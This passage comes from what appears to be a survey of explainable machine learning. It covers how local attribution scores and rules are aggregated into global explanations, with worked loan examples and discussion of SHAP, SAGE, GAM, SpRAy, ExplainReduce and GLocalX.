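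With free text, one first has to decide what to aggregate. Sarpong and Commey list the open choices for large language models. The output to explain could be the score of a single token (a word or piece of a word), the probability of a whole answer, or whether the answer is correct. The features could be tokens, sentences, documents or the system prompt. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026), on the automated assessment of teaching from transcripts, scores whole sentences. Because a sentence rarely occurs twice, it averages each sentence's absolute SHAP value over repeated runs of the explainer instead of over inputs. On average across 1,230 transcripts, fewer than two of the ten highest-scoring sentences were also among the ten that language models themselves named.

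Another solution is to group scores by the role each piece of text plays in the prompt. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025) computes a gradient-times-input score for every token of a safety-related prompt, then adds up the scores separately for the background sentences and the question. Every prompt has both parts, whatever its wording, so the totals can be compared across prompts and models. Among several versions of Qwen2.5-7B with different safety training, only the one trained on chains of consequences had a significantly higher positive total for the question than for the background.

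## What a global impact score does and does not show

People tend to read a global impact score as a claim about the model: features at the top of the list drive the predictions, and features at the bottom don't matter. Neither conclusion follows from the score alone. Suppose a model rates 100 loan applicants, and an explainer returns these attribution scores, in points:

- **Income:** +0.5 for half of the applicants and −0.5 for the other half.
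- **Savings:** +0.2 for half and −0.2 for the other half.
- **Postcode:** −1.5 for ten applicants from one district and 0 for everyone else.
- **Past bankruptcy:** −6 for two applicants from other districts and 0 for everyone else.

The table summarises each feature's scores in five ways. The range is the highest score minus the lowest, and the typical range is the 95th percentile minus the 5th. The last column is the share of applicants for whom the feature has the largest absolute score.

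| Feature | Signed mean | Mean absolute value | Range | Typical range | Largest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | **0.50** | 1.0 | 1.0 | **88%** |
| Savings | 0 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0% |
| Postcode | **−0.15** | 0.15 | 1.5 | **1.5** | 10% |
| Bankruptcy | −0.12 | 0.12 | **6.0** | 0 | 2% |

In the signed mean, income cancels to zero, although it is the largest influence on 88 of the 100 applicants. Averaging absolute values solves that problem but ranks bankruptcy last. Bankruptcy outweighs everything else in the model for two people, but averaging over all 100 makes it look negligible. Postcode ranks third, below savings, but within the one district its mean absolute value is 1.5, which is ten times its value for the whole dataset and three times that of income. Someone checking the ranking for discrimination by district would probably miss this.

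Chang, Fishman and Neel (2023), in *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, searched real datasets for groups like this. In one of them, COMPAS, which contains records on criminal defendants, they used a random forest to predict who would reoffend within two years. The average SHAP value of age was 0.012 over all defendants and 0.41 in a subgroup of 4 per cent, defined mainly by being Asian-American. The ratio between these averages means little because they are signed, and large positive and negative scores could cancel to give 0.012. But the researchers measured the gap on held-out data, so it isn't just a product of searching through many groups. In another subgroup, largely Native American and African American men, the number of prior offences mattered much more than it did overall. Training a separate model for that group raised its accuracy by 7 per cent.

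### Showing developers several rankings

Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, interviewed ten machine-learning developers about the explanation tools they used. All ten relied on ranking features by mean absolute value somewhere in their work. They used the ranking to get a first impression of a model, check it against their expectations, choose features for closer study and present results to others. They also knew it had weaknesses. One called such rankings "somewhat arbitrary", and some pointed out that the mean undervalues features that are rare but influential when they occur.

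Okeson and colleagues then compared the usual ranking with three others, based on the range, the typical range, and how often a feature is among the top three for a prediction. Their first model used the Adult dataset, from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because a few people had extremely high losses. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute value, at 0.73, but was among the top three features for only 20 per cent of people. Weekly working hours had a lower mean, 0.43, but were among the top three for 34 per cent.

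The second model used data from NHANES, a long-running American health study, to predict the risk of death. Red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white count also ranked highly by typical range. The red count's large range may therefore come from a few outliers.

Seven of the ten developers came back for a second study. Each saw a notebook with the usual ranking and plots of the individual scores, then a notebook that added the other three rankings. With each notebook, the interviewer asked what the model had learned, how they would explain it to someone outside the field, and what they would do next to debug it. Five of the seven investigated disagreements between the rankings. One worked out that outliers caused capital gain's high mean. Another looked into diastolic blood pressure because of its place in the top-three ranking, and found patients with readings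 below 20, which are probably missing or mistyped values.

The extra rankings also made the developers less certain. One was "not sure which one to trust", and another said the rankings had "broadened my confidence intervals". The researchers had hoped for this, since most of the first answers rested on a few features at the top of one list. It is unclear whether the second answers were better, because nobody graded them. Everyone also saw the notebooks in the same order, so some of the change may come from looking twice. The plots in the first notebook already showed how the scores were spread, but had not made the developers cautious. Their most common worry about using several rankings was the time it would take.

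### A score of zero for a feature that the model uses

All of these statistics take the attribution scores as given. If a feature's SHAP value is zero for every input in the data, its mean, range and top-three frequency are also zero, but the feature may not be safe to discard. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, by Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, shows this for SHAP with marginal masking. The paper defines a feature as safe to discard if two inputs that differ only in that feature always get the same prediction.

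Their counterexample has two features, and all the data lie on a ring. The function clearly depends on feature 1 along the ring, yet the SHAP value of feature 1 is zero at every point. This is possible because marginal masking combines the first coordinate of one point with the second coordinate of another. Many of these combinations fall in the hole or outside the ring, where there are no data. The function's values there don't affect any real prediction, but they do affect the scores, and one can choose them so that the scores cancel.

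The researchers found suitable values for the function with a linear program, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. This works because SHAP values are linear in the function's values. The researchers required a score of zero at every data point and maximised the difference in output between two points that share a value for feature 2 but differ in feature 1.

A grid of nine cells is enough to check the effect by hand. Suppose the data occupy only the four cells in bold, equally often, and the function has these values:

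| | $x_1 = -1$ | $x_1 = 0$ | $x_1 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2 = 1$ | 3 | **0** | −3 |
| $x_2 = 0$ | **−1** | 0 | **1** |
| $x_2 = -1$ | 3 | **0** | −3 |

In all four bold cells, the output is simply $x_1$. Now explain the prediction of 1 at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$. With both features masked, the output is 0, the average over the data. If the explainer reveals feature 1 first, it fills in $x_2$ from the data, where 0 makes up half of the values and 1 and −1 a quarter each:

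$$\tfrac14(-3) + \tfrac12(1) + \tfrac14(-3) = -1$$

Feature 1 has lowered the output by 1. If the explainer reveals feature 2 first, the output is $\tfrac14(-1) + \tfrac12(0) + \tfrac14(1) = 0$, and adding feature 1 raises it to 1. Feature 1's contributions of −1 and +1 average to zero, and its average is also zero at the other three data points. Feature 2 gets all the credit for this prediction, although the function returns feature 1 on every real input.

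Conditional masking would have avoided the error because it never evaluates the corners. Here it gives feature 1 a score of 1 and feature 2 a score of 0.

A trained model is unlikely to have corners like these by accident. The counterexample shows that a zero score offers no guarantee, but it doesn't show how often the inference fails in practice. The failure could also be deliberate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point to earlier work that used the same gap to make an unfair model look fair.

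### Looking beyond the data

They propose including the points where the explainer evaluates the function. The extended support consists of every combination of the features' individual values, including combinations that don't occur in the data. In the example, it is the full grid. Their main theorem is that the SHAP value of feature $i$ is zero everywhere on the extended support if and only if the function doesn't depend on feature $i$ anywhere on it. Because the extended support contains all the real data, such a feature is safe to discard.

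One direction is easy, since a feature that never changes the output never earns any credit. For the other, split the Shapley formula into two parts:

$$\phi_i = A_i f - B_i f$$

$A_i f$ is a weighted average of the outputs with feature $i$ present, and $B_i f$ is the same average with feature $i$ masked, so $B_i f$ cannot depend on feature $i$. If the score is zero everywhere, $A_i f$ equals $B_i f$ and cannot depend on feature $i$ either. Showing that $f$ itself doesn't depend on feature $i$ requires proving that $A_i$ is invertible, meaning that its averaging can be undone. This is the hard part, because the order of masking operations matters when features are dependent. The proof uses Lie theory, the mathematics of operations that don't commute, to put all the masking operations into triangular form at once. One of the terms in $A_i$ is the unmasked function, which keeps the diagonal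 positive and makes $A_i$ invertible.

Real scores are rarely exactly zero, so a second theorem covers small ones. Let the model's output lie between 0 and 1, and let $\epsilon$ be the feature's mean absolute SHAP value when every feature varies independently over its own values. Then some function that ignores the feature approximates the model with a mean squared error below $d^2\epsilon$, where $d$ is the number of features.

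This bound is loose. A constant prediction of ½ has a mean squared error of at most 0.25, so the bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below 0.0025 with ten features, or below 0.000025 with 100.

Putting the idea into practice takes one extra step:

1. Shuffle each column of the data table independently.
2. Run KernelSHAP on the shuffled table, using its rows both as the inputs to explain and as the source of masked values.
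3. Average the absolute scores of each feature.

In the grid example, shuffling moves a quarter of the rows into the corners, where feature 1 scores 2 or −2, so the feature's mean absolute score rises from 0 to 0.5. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved a version of the bound for KernelSHAP itself, with an added term for sampling error. This version holds even if KernelSHAP estimates the true SHAP values poorly.

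The drawback is that shuffled rows can be unrealistic. A table of patients will again contain three-year-olds as tall as adults, this time as inputs to explain. A high score may then reflect only the model's behaviour on patients who don't exist. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the function $x_1 - x_2$ for two features that are always equal. Its output on real data is always 0, so neither feature is needed, but after shuffling both get substantial scores. Shuffling therefore tends to keep too many features rather than too few.

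A small score can also be misleading, because the bound limits the average error over shuffled rows. If few of these rows resemble real ones, the error on real data can be much larger.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues intend their procedure for people who already use SHAP to select features. They don't recommend it as a first choice, since better methods exist. In the scientific papers they reviewed, researchers mostly used the scores to choose features for closer study, such as the top 4 of 32 in a study of wastewater treatment, and were cautious about deleting the rest.

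### Influence and accuracy

Even a score that correctly measures a feature's influence on the output doesn't show whether that influence makes the predictions better. SHAP values depend only on the model's output, and the true outcome $Y$ appears nowhere in the formula. Other global measures start from the model's error. One is permutation importance, the increase in the average loss $L$ after shuffling a column:

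$$\text{PFI}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X))\big]$$

where $\tilde X_j$ is the shuffled feature and $X_{-j}$ stands for the others.

SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), which Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) introduced in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, applies the Shapley formula to the loss. The payoff for a set of features $S$ is the reduction in loss compared with always predicting the average:

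$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f_\varnothing)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f_S(X_S))\big]$$

Here $f_S$ is the model with all features outside $S$ masked, and $f_\varnothing$ is the model's average prediction. The scores add up to the total reduction in loss. They equal the average of SHAP values computed on the loss for each input, but estimating them directly took 100 to 10,000 times fewer model runs.

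A small example separates the two kinds of measure. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability. The true outcome is $x_1$, but the model predicts $x_1 + x_2$. With squared error as the loss, the scores are:

| Feature | Mean absolute SHAP value | Permutation importance | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Both features move the output equally, so their SHAP scores are equal. But $x_2$ is pure noise, so its SAGE value is negative because the model would predict better without it. Its permutation importance is zero because shuffling noise doesn't make the predictions any less accurate. Checking whether a lender's model uses postcode at all requires a measure of influence on the output, since a feature can have a low SAGE value and still affect the output. A measure based on accuracy is the right one for deciding which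 measurements are worth collecting.

Measures based on the loss can also expose faults in the data. Lundberg and colleagues simulated the use of a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take, and swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through. The model's overall error looked normal, but in a plot of SHAP values for the loss, one room's score changed visibly at the moment of the swap. The same kind of plot uncovered a real, unnoticed fault in the hospital's records. In a similar test, Covert and colleagues changed the units of call duration in a bank's marketing data, and that feature's SAGE value changed markedly.

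SAGE has little advantage over the simpler permutation test for ranking features by predictive power. Covert and colleagues retrained models on several thousand subsets of features and correlated each model's performance with the total importance of its features. The correlations were 0.994 for SAGE and 0.992 for permutation on the bank data, 0.957 for both on credit data, and 0.487 and 0.486 on images of handwritten digits. The comparison did not include mean absolute SHAP values, so we can't tell from it how well those would predict performance.

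### When features carry the same information

Starting from the loss doesn't remove the problem of unrealistic inputs. For the function $x_1 - x_2$ with two equal features, Ewald and colleagues calculate a permutation importance of 2 for $x_1$ when the outcome is unrelated noise, although the feature never affects a real prediction. They also trained a model whose fitted formula contained the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$, although these two nearly identical features had nothing to do with the outcome. The two parts cancel on real data but not once one column is shuffled, so permutation importance marked both features as relevant. *TRIP* (2025) offers a statistical test of whether the permutation scores are reliable, based on how much the model extrapolates on shuffled rows. Users can run it before turning to slower methods such as retraining without the feature.

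Conditional masking keeps the inputs realistic but passes credit between related features. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, simulated two features with a correlation of 0.6 and an outcome that depends only on the first. SAGE with conditional masking still gave the second a clearly nonzero score. They argue that a feature should score zero exactly when it adds no information about the outcome beyond what the others provide. Covert and colleagues accept that a feature the model doesn't use can get credit, and consider this desirable in some cases.

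Which view is right depends on the purpose. Ewald and colleagues describe a doctor who has several biomarkers for a disease and may want to know either which are associated with it or which are still worth measuring once the others are known. These questions need different scores, because a biomarker that duplicates another can be associated with the disease without being worth measuring.

A study can report more than one measure. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) uses permutation importance, with 30 shuffles per feature, to measure each feature's effect on accuracy, and SHAP values to measure the size and direction of its effect on predictions.

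## Choosing or grouping local explanations instead of averaging them

In the loan example, averaging hid the weight of postcode in one district. Separate averages for each district would have shown it, but only someone who already suspected the district would have known to compute them. Several methods avoid this problem by keeping each local explanation whole. Some choose a few explanations for a person to read, while others group all of them and describe each group.

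### Picking a few explanations to read

Ribeiro and colleagues assumed that a user has time for only $B$ explanations, and designed the submodular pick to choose them. It takes the grid of absolute scores $W_{ij}$ and LIME's square-root importance $I_j$, and looks for the set $V$ of at most $B$ inputs with the greatest coverage:

$$c(V) = \sum_j \mathbb{1}\big[W_{ij} > 0 \text{ for some } i \in V\big]\; I_j$$

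A feature counts once, however many of the chosen explanations contain it, so a second explanation with the same features adds nothing. Finding the best set is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm is fast on every case, so the pick is greedy. It repeatedly adds the explanation that increases coverage most, until it has $B$ of them. Coverage is submodular, meaning the gain from adding an explanation never increases as the set grows. This guarantees that the greedy choice reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible coverage.

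Suppose LIME returns these scores for four loan applicants, and the budget is two:

| Applicant | Income | Savings | Postcode | Bankruptcy | Coverage alone | Gain after applicant 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6 | +5 | 0 | 0 | **7** | – |
| 2 | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | +4 | −3 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 3 | **3** |
| Importance $I_j$ | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | | |

The method picks applicant 1 first, then applicant 4, who has the lowest coverage alone but adds both missing features. The user has now seen all four features, but not that income counted heavily against applicant 2. The grid holds absolute values, so applicant 2 looks redundant after applicant 1. The size of a score doesn't affect whether a feature is covered either, so applicant 4's −1 covers postcode just as well as applicant 3's −3 would. The method also needs some scores to be zero, which LIME ensures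 by limiting the number of features in each explanation. If an explainer gives every feature a nonzero score, the first explanation covers everything and the remaining choices are arbitrary.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the submodular pick on simulated and real users. For the simulation, they added ten artificial words that were linked to the class in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They then trained pairs of random forests whose validation accuracy was almost equal but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5 per cent. The simulated user distrusted any artificial word that appeared in the explanations and chose the forest with fewer untrustworthy predictions. Across 800 runs, this user chose the better forest more often with the submodular pick than with randomly selected explanations, especially when shown only a few explanations.

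The real users were crowd workers, 100 in each condition, who compared two classifiers that separate Christian from atheist newsgroup posts. The first was 94.0 per cent accurate on held-out posts but only 57.3 per cent accurate on religious and atheist websites. The second, trained on posts without many of the misleading words, scored 88.6 and 69.0 per cent. The workers saw six explanations of up to six words each, and they identified the second classifier as the better one more often when the explanations were chosen by submodular pick than at random. In another experiment, workers marked words to delete from the first classifier over three rounds. They removed 200 words on average with submodular pick and 157 with random selection, and submodular pick led to higher accuracy on the websites.

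Van der Linden and colleagues object that this method of choosing cases was tested only against random selection, and that it remains unclear whether the chosen cases represent the model's overall behaviour. The method also doesn't report how many other cases each explanation stands for.

### Grouping feature rankings

Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, added that number. Their method, global attribution mapping (GAM), divides each feature's absolute score by the explanation's total and treats the resulting shares as a weighted ranking. For two explanations with shares $a$ and $b$, the distance is a weighted form of Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs of features that the two rankings put in opposite orders:

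$$d(a,b) = \sum_{i<j} a_i b_i\, a_j b_j\; \mathbb{1}\big[a \text{ and } b \text{ order } i \text{ and } j \text{ differently}\big]$$

For data with many features, they offer a faster distance based on squared differences in rank.

GAM then runs K-medoids, a clustering algorithm that represents each group by one of its members, the medoid. The algorithm starts with $K$ random explanations as medoids, assigns every other explanation to the nearest one, and replaces each medoid with the member that has the smallest total distance to the rest of its group. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. GAM outputs the $K$ medoids, each with the share of cases in its group.

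In the main test, a small neural network classified points with two features. Feature A alone was informative for half of the points, and feature B alone for the other half. GAM used LIME scores to divide 2,000 test points into a group of 953, in which A had 93 per cent of the importance, and a group of 1,047, in which B had 95 per cent. When A was the informative feature for 75 per cent of the points, the groups had 1,436 and 564 members, or 72 and 28 per cent. An average over the whole dataset would have given both features substantial importance without showing that the model rarely relied on both at once.

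The groups were less distinct on real data. Ibrahim and colleagues explained a mushroom classifier with LIME, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. They sorted each explainer's explanations into three groups. With DeepLIFT, the three groups shared about eight of their top ten features, so the separate lists added little to a single ranking.

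The user studies are weak evidence for grouping. Of 55 crowd workers who had to remove the three least important features from a credit model, 94 per cent picked the three that were pure noise, but a single global ranking could also have shown that those features were unimportant. A separate group of 55 credit modellers split almost equally between preferring GAM, preferring the submodular pick and having no preference.

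### Grouping heatmaps

These rankings require features that are comparable across inputs, and image patches are not. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) instead compared positions in the image in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. Their method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), groups heatmaps that show the score of every pixel. The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an explainer that passes the output back through the network and divides each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions.

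1. Compute a heatmap for each image of a class and shrink it to a grid of 20 by 20 cells.
2. Link each heatmap to its $k$ most similar ones, with $k = \log n$ for $n$ images.
3. Form the matrix $L = D - A$, where $A$ records the links and the diagonal matrix $D$ counts them for each heatmap.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of $L$ and use them to decide how many groups to form.

The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so SpRAy looks for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a sudden jump, called the eigengap. A person then inspects the groups.

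Lapuschkin and colleagues applied this to a neural network and a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small local patterns. Both classified photographs from the PASCAL VOC benchmark and recognised horses about equally well, with average precision of 81.60 per cent for the network and 80.45 per cent for the Fisher vector classifier. SpRAy separated the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horses into four groups. One highlighted the horse and rider, one highlighted hurdles, and two highlighted a copyright tag near the edge of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried this tag. When the researchers cut it out, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier predicted "horse". They call such a model a Clever Hans predictor, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading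 its trainer's reactions.

The researchers already knew about the tag from inspecting heatmaps by hand, but with SpRAy they discovered that the neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the borders of the image. To make photographs square, they had padded them by repeating the pixels at the edge, which for aeroplanes usually produced plain blue strips. The aeroplane score fell sharply when they padded with random noise instead, and rose when they padded pictures of other things with sky blue. These tests don't depend on the heatmaps, so they are good evidence that the model uses the border.

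Each artefact sits in a predictable place, which suits SpRAy because it compares heatmaps by position. Even so, SpRAy split the tag into two groups because it falls in different places in portrait and landscape pictures. A cue that moves around the image should be harder to find. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tried SpRAy on harder cases, where very few training images lacked the misleading cue. Methods that correct models that rely on such cues needed group labels, so they ran these methods once with the true labels and once with SpRAy's. SpRAy struggled with complex features and with severe imbalance between the groups, but Delzer and Bender know of no broadly suitable alternative except labelling by hand.

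SpRAy is still used on medical images. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applies the same steps to heatmaps of brain scans and computes a mean heatmap for each group.

### Keeping a few local models that predict

A LIME explanation is a small linear model, so one can also ask how well it predicts the original model's output on other inputs. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *ExplainReduce*, use this to reduce hundreds of local models to a small "proxy set". Let $g_i$ be the local model for input $i$, and let $\ell$ measure the difference between two predictions. The loss of a proxy set $S$ is

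$$\mathcal{L}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \min_{i \in S}\, \ell\big(g_i(x_j),\, f(x_j)\big)$$

The coverage $C(S)$ is the share of inputs for which at least one proxy has a loss no greater than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The submodular pick covers features, whereas this definition covers cases. The user can maximise coverage, minimise loss, or combine the two:

$$U(S) = \lambda\, C(S) + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{base}} - \mathcal{L}(S)}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{base}}}$$

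where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{base}}$ is the loss of a starting point such as a single model, and $\lambda$ is usually 0.5. A greedy algorithm adds one proxy at a time, with the same 63 per cent guarantee, which for loss applies to the reduction achieved. In a check with 100 LIME explanations and five proxies, it reached 97 to 99 per cent of the best possible coverage.

The experiments covered twelve datasets and several explainers. On most datasets, about five proxies predicted the model's output on new inputs at least as well as 500 local explanations did, and adding more proxies helped little. On synthetic data with four clusters, each following its own linear formula, the proxies came close to the true formulas. For a classifier of particle jets, four proxies were consistent with physical theory. For example, wider jets counted towards "gluon" rather than "quark".

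Seppäläinen and colleagues also compared their combined objective with the submodular pick, an integer-programming method and GLocalX, which merges local rules. It generally matched or beat all three. It took seconds, whereas the integer-programming method and GLocalX took hundreds or thousands of seconds on the Adult census data.

On that dataset, however, a single linear model for everybody predicted the original model's output on new people better than even the full set of local explanations. The single model came within the tolerance for only about 60 per cent of the training cases, fewer than the proxy sets did. The proxy sets do better on training cases because each case gets the proxy that fits it best, which can only be chosen by knowing the original model's output. A new case gets the proxy of the most similar training case, which may be the wrong one. High coverage therefore doesn't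 show that a user could tell which proxy fits a new case. The method also doesn't require cases that share a proxy to lie close together, unlike methods that split the input space into regions.

### Merging events in time series

In a time series, the same pattern can occur earlier in one recording than in another, so columns and fixed positions don't line up across recordings. In *L2GTX*, Mekonnen, Longo and colleagues (2026) group events (rises, falls, peaks and troughs) instead. Their local explainer, LOMATCE, perturbs segments of a series, clusters the events in the perturbed copies and fits a linear model to the number of events in each cluster, using the coefficients as attribution scores.

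L2GTX merges similar clusters of the same event type across recordings. It then uses the merged clusters as features in a submodular pick, which selects recordings that cover the most important clusters. For each covered cluster, it reports the average timing of the events and either their duration or their height, with standard deviations. The result is a list of typical events for each class.

Mekonnen and colleagues tested it on six datasets, including heartbeats, engine noise and coffee spectra, with two neural networks. On coffee, both networks relied on the same part of the spectrum. High peaks there indicated Robusta, and a mix of lower peaks and troughs indicated Arabica. These patterns agree with earlier spectroscopy.

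Their measure of global faithfulness is the average $R^2$ of the local linear models for the selected recordings, where 1 means a perfect fit. It ranged from about 0.50 for one network on a synthetic dataset to 0.83 for the same network on heartbeats. The measure scores the local explanations before merging, so merging can affect it only by changing which recordings the pick selects. They conclude that merging preserves faithfulness because the measure hardly changed when they merged clusters much more aggressively, but a summary that combined unrelated events could score just as well.

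### The number of groups and the distance between explanations

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), which extends SpRAy to larger datasets, describes choosing the number of clusters as critical. The eigengap helps with this choice only if the groups are well separated. Lapuschkin and colleagues show this with points drawn from four normal distributions whose centres are 2 apart. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the gap indicates four groups, but at 0.8 it disappears. In L2GTX, the user sets the maximum distance at which two clusters can merge. ExplainReduce users can add proxies until the loss stops falling.

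GAM uses the silhouette score, which compares each case's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group and has a maximum of 1. For a classifier of iris flowers, the score was 0.65 with two groups, 0.95 with three and 0.78 with four. The three groups matched the three species, with one exception.

A high silhouette score means little if the distance is poorly chosen. With GAM's Kendall distance, every pair among the four loan applicants has a distance of zero, because the formula drops any feature that lacks a score in one or both explanations, and no two applicants share more than one feature. Even applicants 1 and 4, who share none, count as identical. The distance is therefore suitable only for explanations in which most features have a nonzero score. It also ignores signs. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) uses cosine distance, which keeps the signs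 and ignores only the overall size of the scores. On its scale of 0 to 2, applicants 1 and 2 are 1.77 apart because income pushes their predictions in opposite directions.

### Groups that come from the explainer

K-medoids returns as many groups as the user asks for, even if the model behaves in only one way. Suppose a model relies equally on two features for every case, and random error in the explainer puts one slightly ahead about half the time. GAM can then report two equal groups, one for each feature. Their silhouette score is 1, the maximum, because the Kendall distance is zero whenever two explanations rank the features in the same order. The only warning is that both medoids give each feature a share close to 50 per cent.

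Running the explainer several times on the same input can help detect this kind of error. If an input changes group from run to run, the grouping partly reflects noise. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) measured variation between runs for LIME, SHAP and DiCE, a method that searches for changes to the input that would alter the prediction. A few runs were usually enough for a reliable estimate, although five were too few on one dataset. On two other datasets, SHAP gave almost identical scores every time.

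Local explanations can produce misleading groups even when their scores are reproducible. When Ibrahim and colleagues replaced LIME with integrated gradients on their two-feature data, the group sizes varied greatly with the baseline. The baseline they settled on assigned 610 points to feature A and 1,390 to feature B, which fits neither the even split nor the version with 75 per cent for A. With DeepLIFT, both the groups and their feature importances varied greatly. Integrated gradients returns the same scores each time it is run with the same baseline, so the problem only shows up when the baseline changes.

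## Building global rules from feature scores

An attribution score can show that income counted against a loan applicant, but not how much income would have been enough. A rule gives a threshold, such as "if income is below 20,000 and there is a past bankruptcy, the model rejects the application." A rule set for a class usually consists of several terms joined by "or", each made up of conditions joined by "and". The fidelity of a rule set is the share of new cases for which the rules and the model predict the same class.

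Some methods start from explainers that return a rule for each prediction, then select or merge those rules. Others start from feature scores, look for features that are often important together, and turn them into rule conditions.

### Selecting anchors

Ribeiro and colleagues computed anchors for an ensemble of 400 trees that predicts whether a loan on the Lending Club website will go bad. A credit score of 649 or less was enough for the prediction "bad loan". For one applicant, the anchor for "good loan" required a credit score between 649 and 699 and a loan amount between \$5,400 and \$10,000. In a model that predicts re-arrest after prison, one anchor included being male, black and unmarried, and they concluded that the model would be unfair if a court used it for bail decisions. They stress that such anchors explain the model on only part of the input space.

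One way to build a global rule set is to compute an anchor for each of many cases, then repeatedly pick the anchor that covers the most cases not yet covered. LIME's submodular pick is greedy in the same way, but it counts newly covered features instead of cases. Suppose one anchor covers 50 cases, a second covers 45, 40 of which the first already covers, and a third covers 20 new ones. The procedure picks the first anchor and then the third, skipping the second, which adds only 5 cases.

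Selecting rules does not change them, so a narrow anchor stays narrow, and covering a dataset can take many anchors. An anchor's precision guarantee applies to perturbed versions of a single input. In a table, these can combine values that never occur together, so precision on real cases may differ.

### Merging rules in GLocalX

GLocalX rewrites the local rules instead of choosing among them. Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021), in *GLocalX*, took their local rules from LORE, an explainer that generates artificial neighbours of an input, fits a small decision tree to the model's predictions for them, and reads off the branch that contains the input. Each local rule begins as a rule set of its own, and the algorithm then merges sets in pairs:

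1. Find the two sets with the most similar coverage. The similarity is the number of cases that both sets cover, divided by the number that at least one of them covers.
2. Draw a batch of cases, 128 in the experiments. Wherever rules from the two sets cover the same case, join them if they predict the same class and cut them if they don't.
3. Keep the merged set if its Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is no worse than that of the two sets side by side. BIC rewards a good fit and penalises complexity. Here the fit is the fidelity of the rules and the complexity is their average length.
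4. If the merge fails this test, try the next most similar pair. Stop when no pair passes.
5. Discard the rules with the lowest fidelity.

A join keeps only the features that appear in both rules and widens their conditions to cover the values either rule allows. Suppose one rule denies loans to office clerks aged 50 or over, and another denies them to office clerks aged 40 or over who ask to borrow more than 5,000. By the definition, the joined rule denies loans to all office clerks aged 40 or over, including a 45-year-old who asks to borrow 3,000, whom neither original rule covered. The result printed in the paper also drops the job condition, which the definition would keep. Setzu and colleagues considered a stricter method that removes a rule only if another rule already contains it, but the remaining rules would have been as local as before.

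A cut shrinks the rule with lower fidelity and leaves the other unchanged. In a simplified version of the paper's example, the higher-fidelity rule denies loans of 10,000 or more to anyone aged 25 or over. The lower-fidelity rule accepts applicants aged 20 or over who want more than 8,000. After the cut, the lower-fidelity rule applies only to ages 20 to 25 and amounts from 8,000 to 10,000. This removes much more than the overlap. For example, a 30-year-old who wants 9,000 met only the lower-fidelity rule before the cut, and now meets neither.

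The finished rules can still overlap and leave cases uncovered. To make a prediction, GLocalX uses the most accurate rule that covers the case, or the majority class if none does.

Setzu and colleagues print the result for a random forest trained on COMPAS, the dataset of criminal defendants. GLocalX reduced about 1,500 local rules to six, with a fidelity of 0.86:

| | Conditions | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
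| 1 | At least 4 prior offences, under 45, male | Will not reoffend |
| 2 | As rule 1, with a light charge | Will not reoffend |
| 3 | Fewer than 4 prior offences, 43 or younger, male, light charge, no past reoffending | Will not reoffend |
| 4 | Past time in prison below 8 | Will reoffend |
| 5 | Past time in prison below 1, fewer than 4 prior offences | Will reoffend |
| 6 | Past time in prison below 8, fewer than 2 prior offences | Will reoffend |

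Six rules are few enough to read, but these are hard to interpret. Four or more prior offences count in a man's favour, and a short time in prison counts against him. Yet people on the "will reoffend" side had an average of 9.9 prior offences, compared with 2.8 on the other side. This would make more sense if the two labels had been swapped in print. Everyone who meets rule 2 also meets rule 1, and everyone who meets rule 5 or 6 also meets rule 4, so rules 2, 5 and 6 can only matter when rules conflict. A 30-year-old man with five prior offences and little time in prison meets both rule 1 and rule 4, and a reader can't tell which one applies without knowing how accurate each is.

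None of the rules include race, but African-Americans made up 70 per cent of the "will reoffend" group and 50 per cent of the other group. Setzu and colleagues took this as a sign of possible bias.

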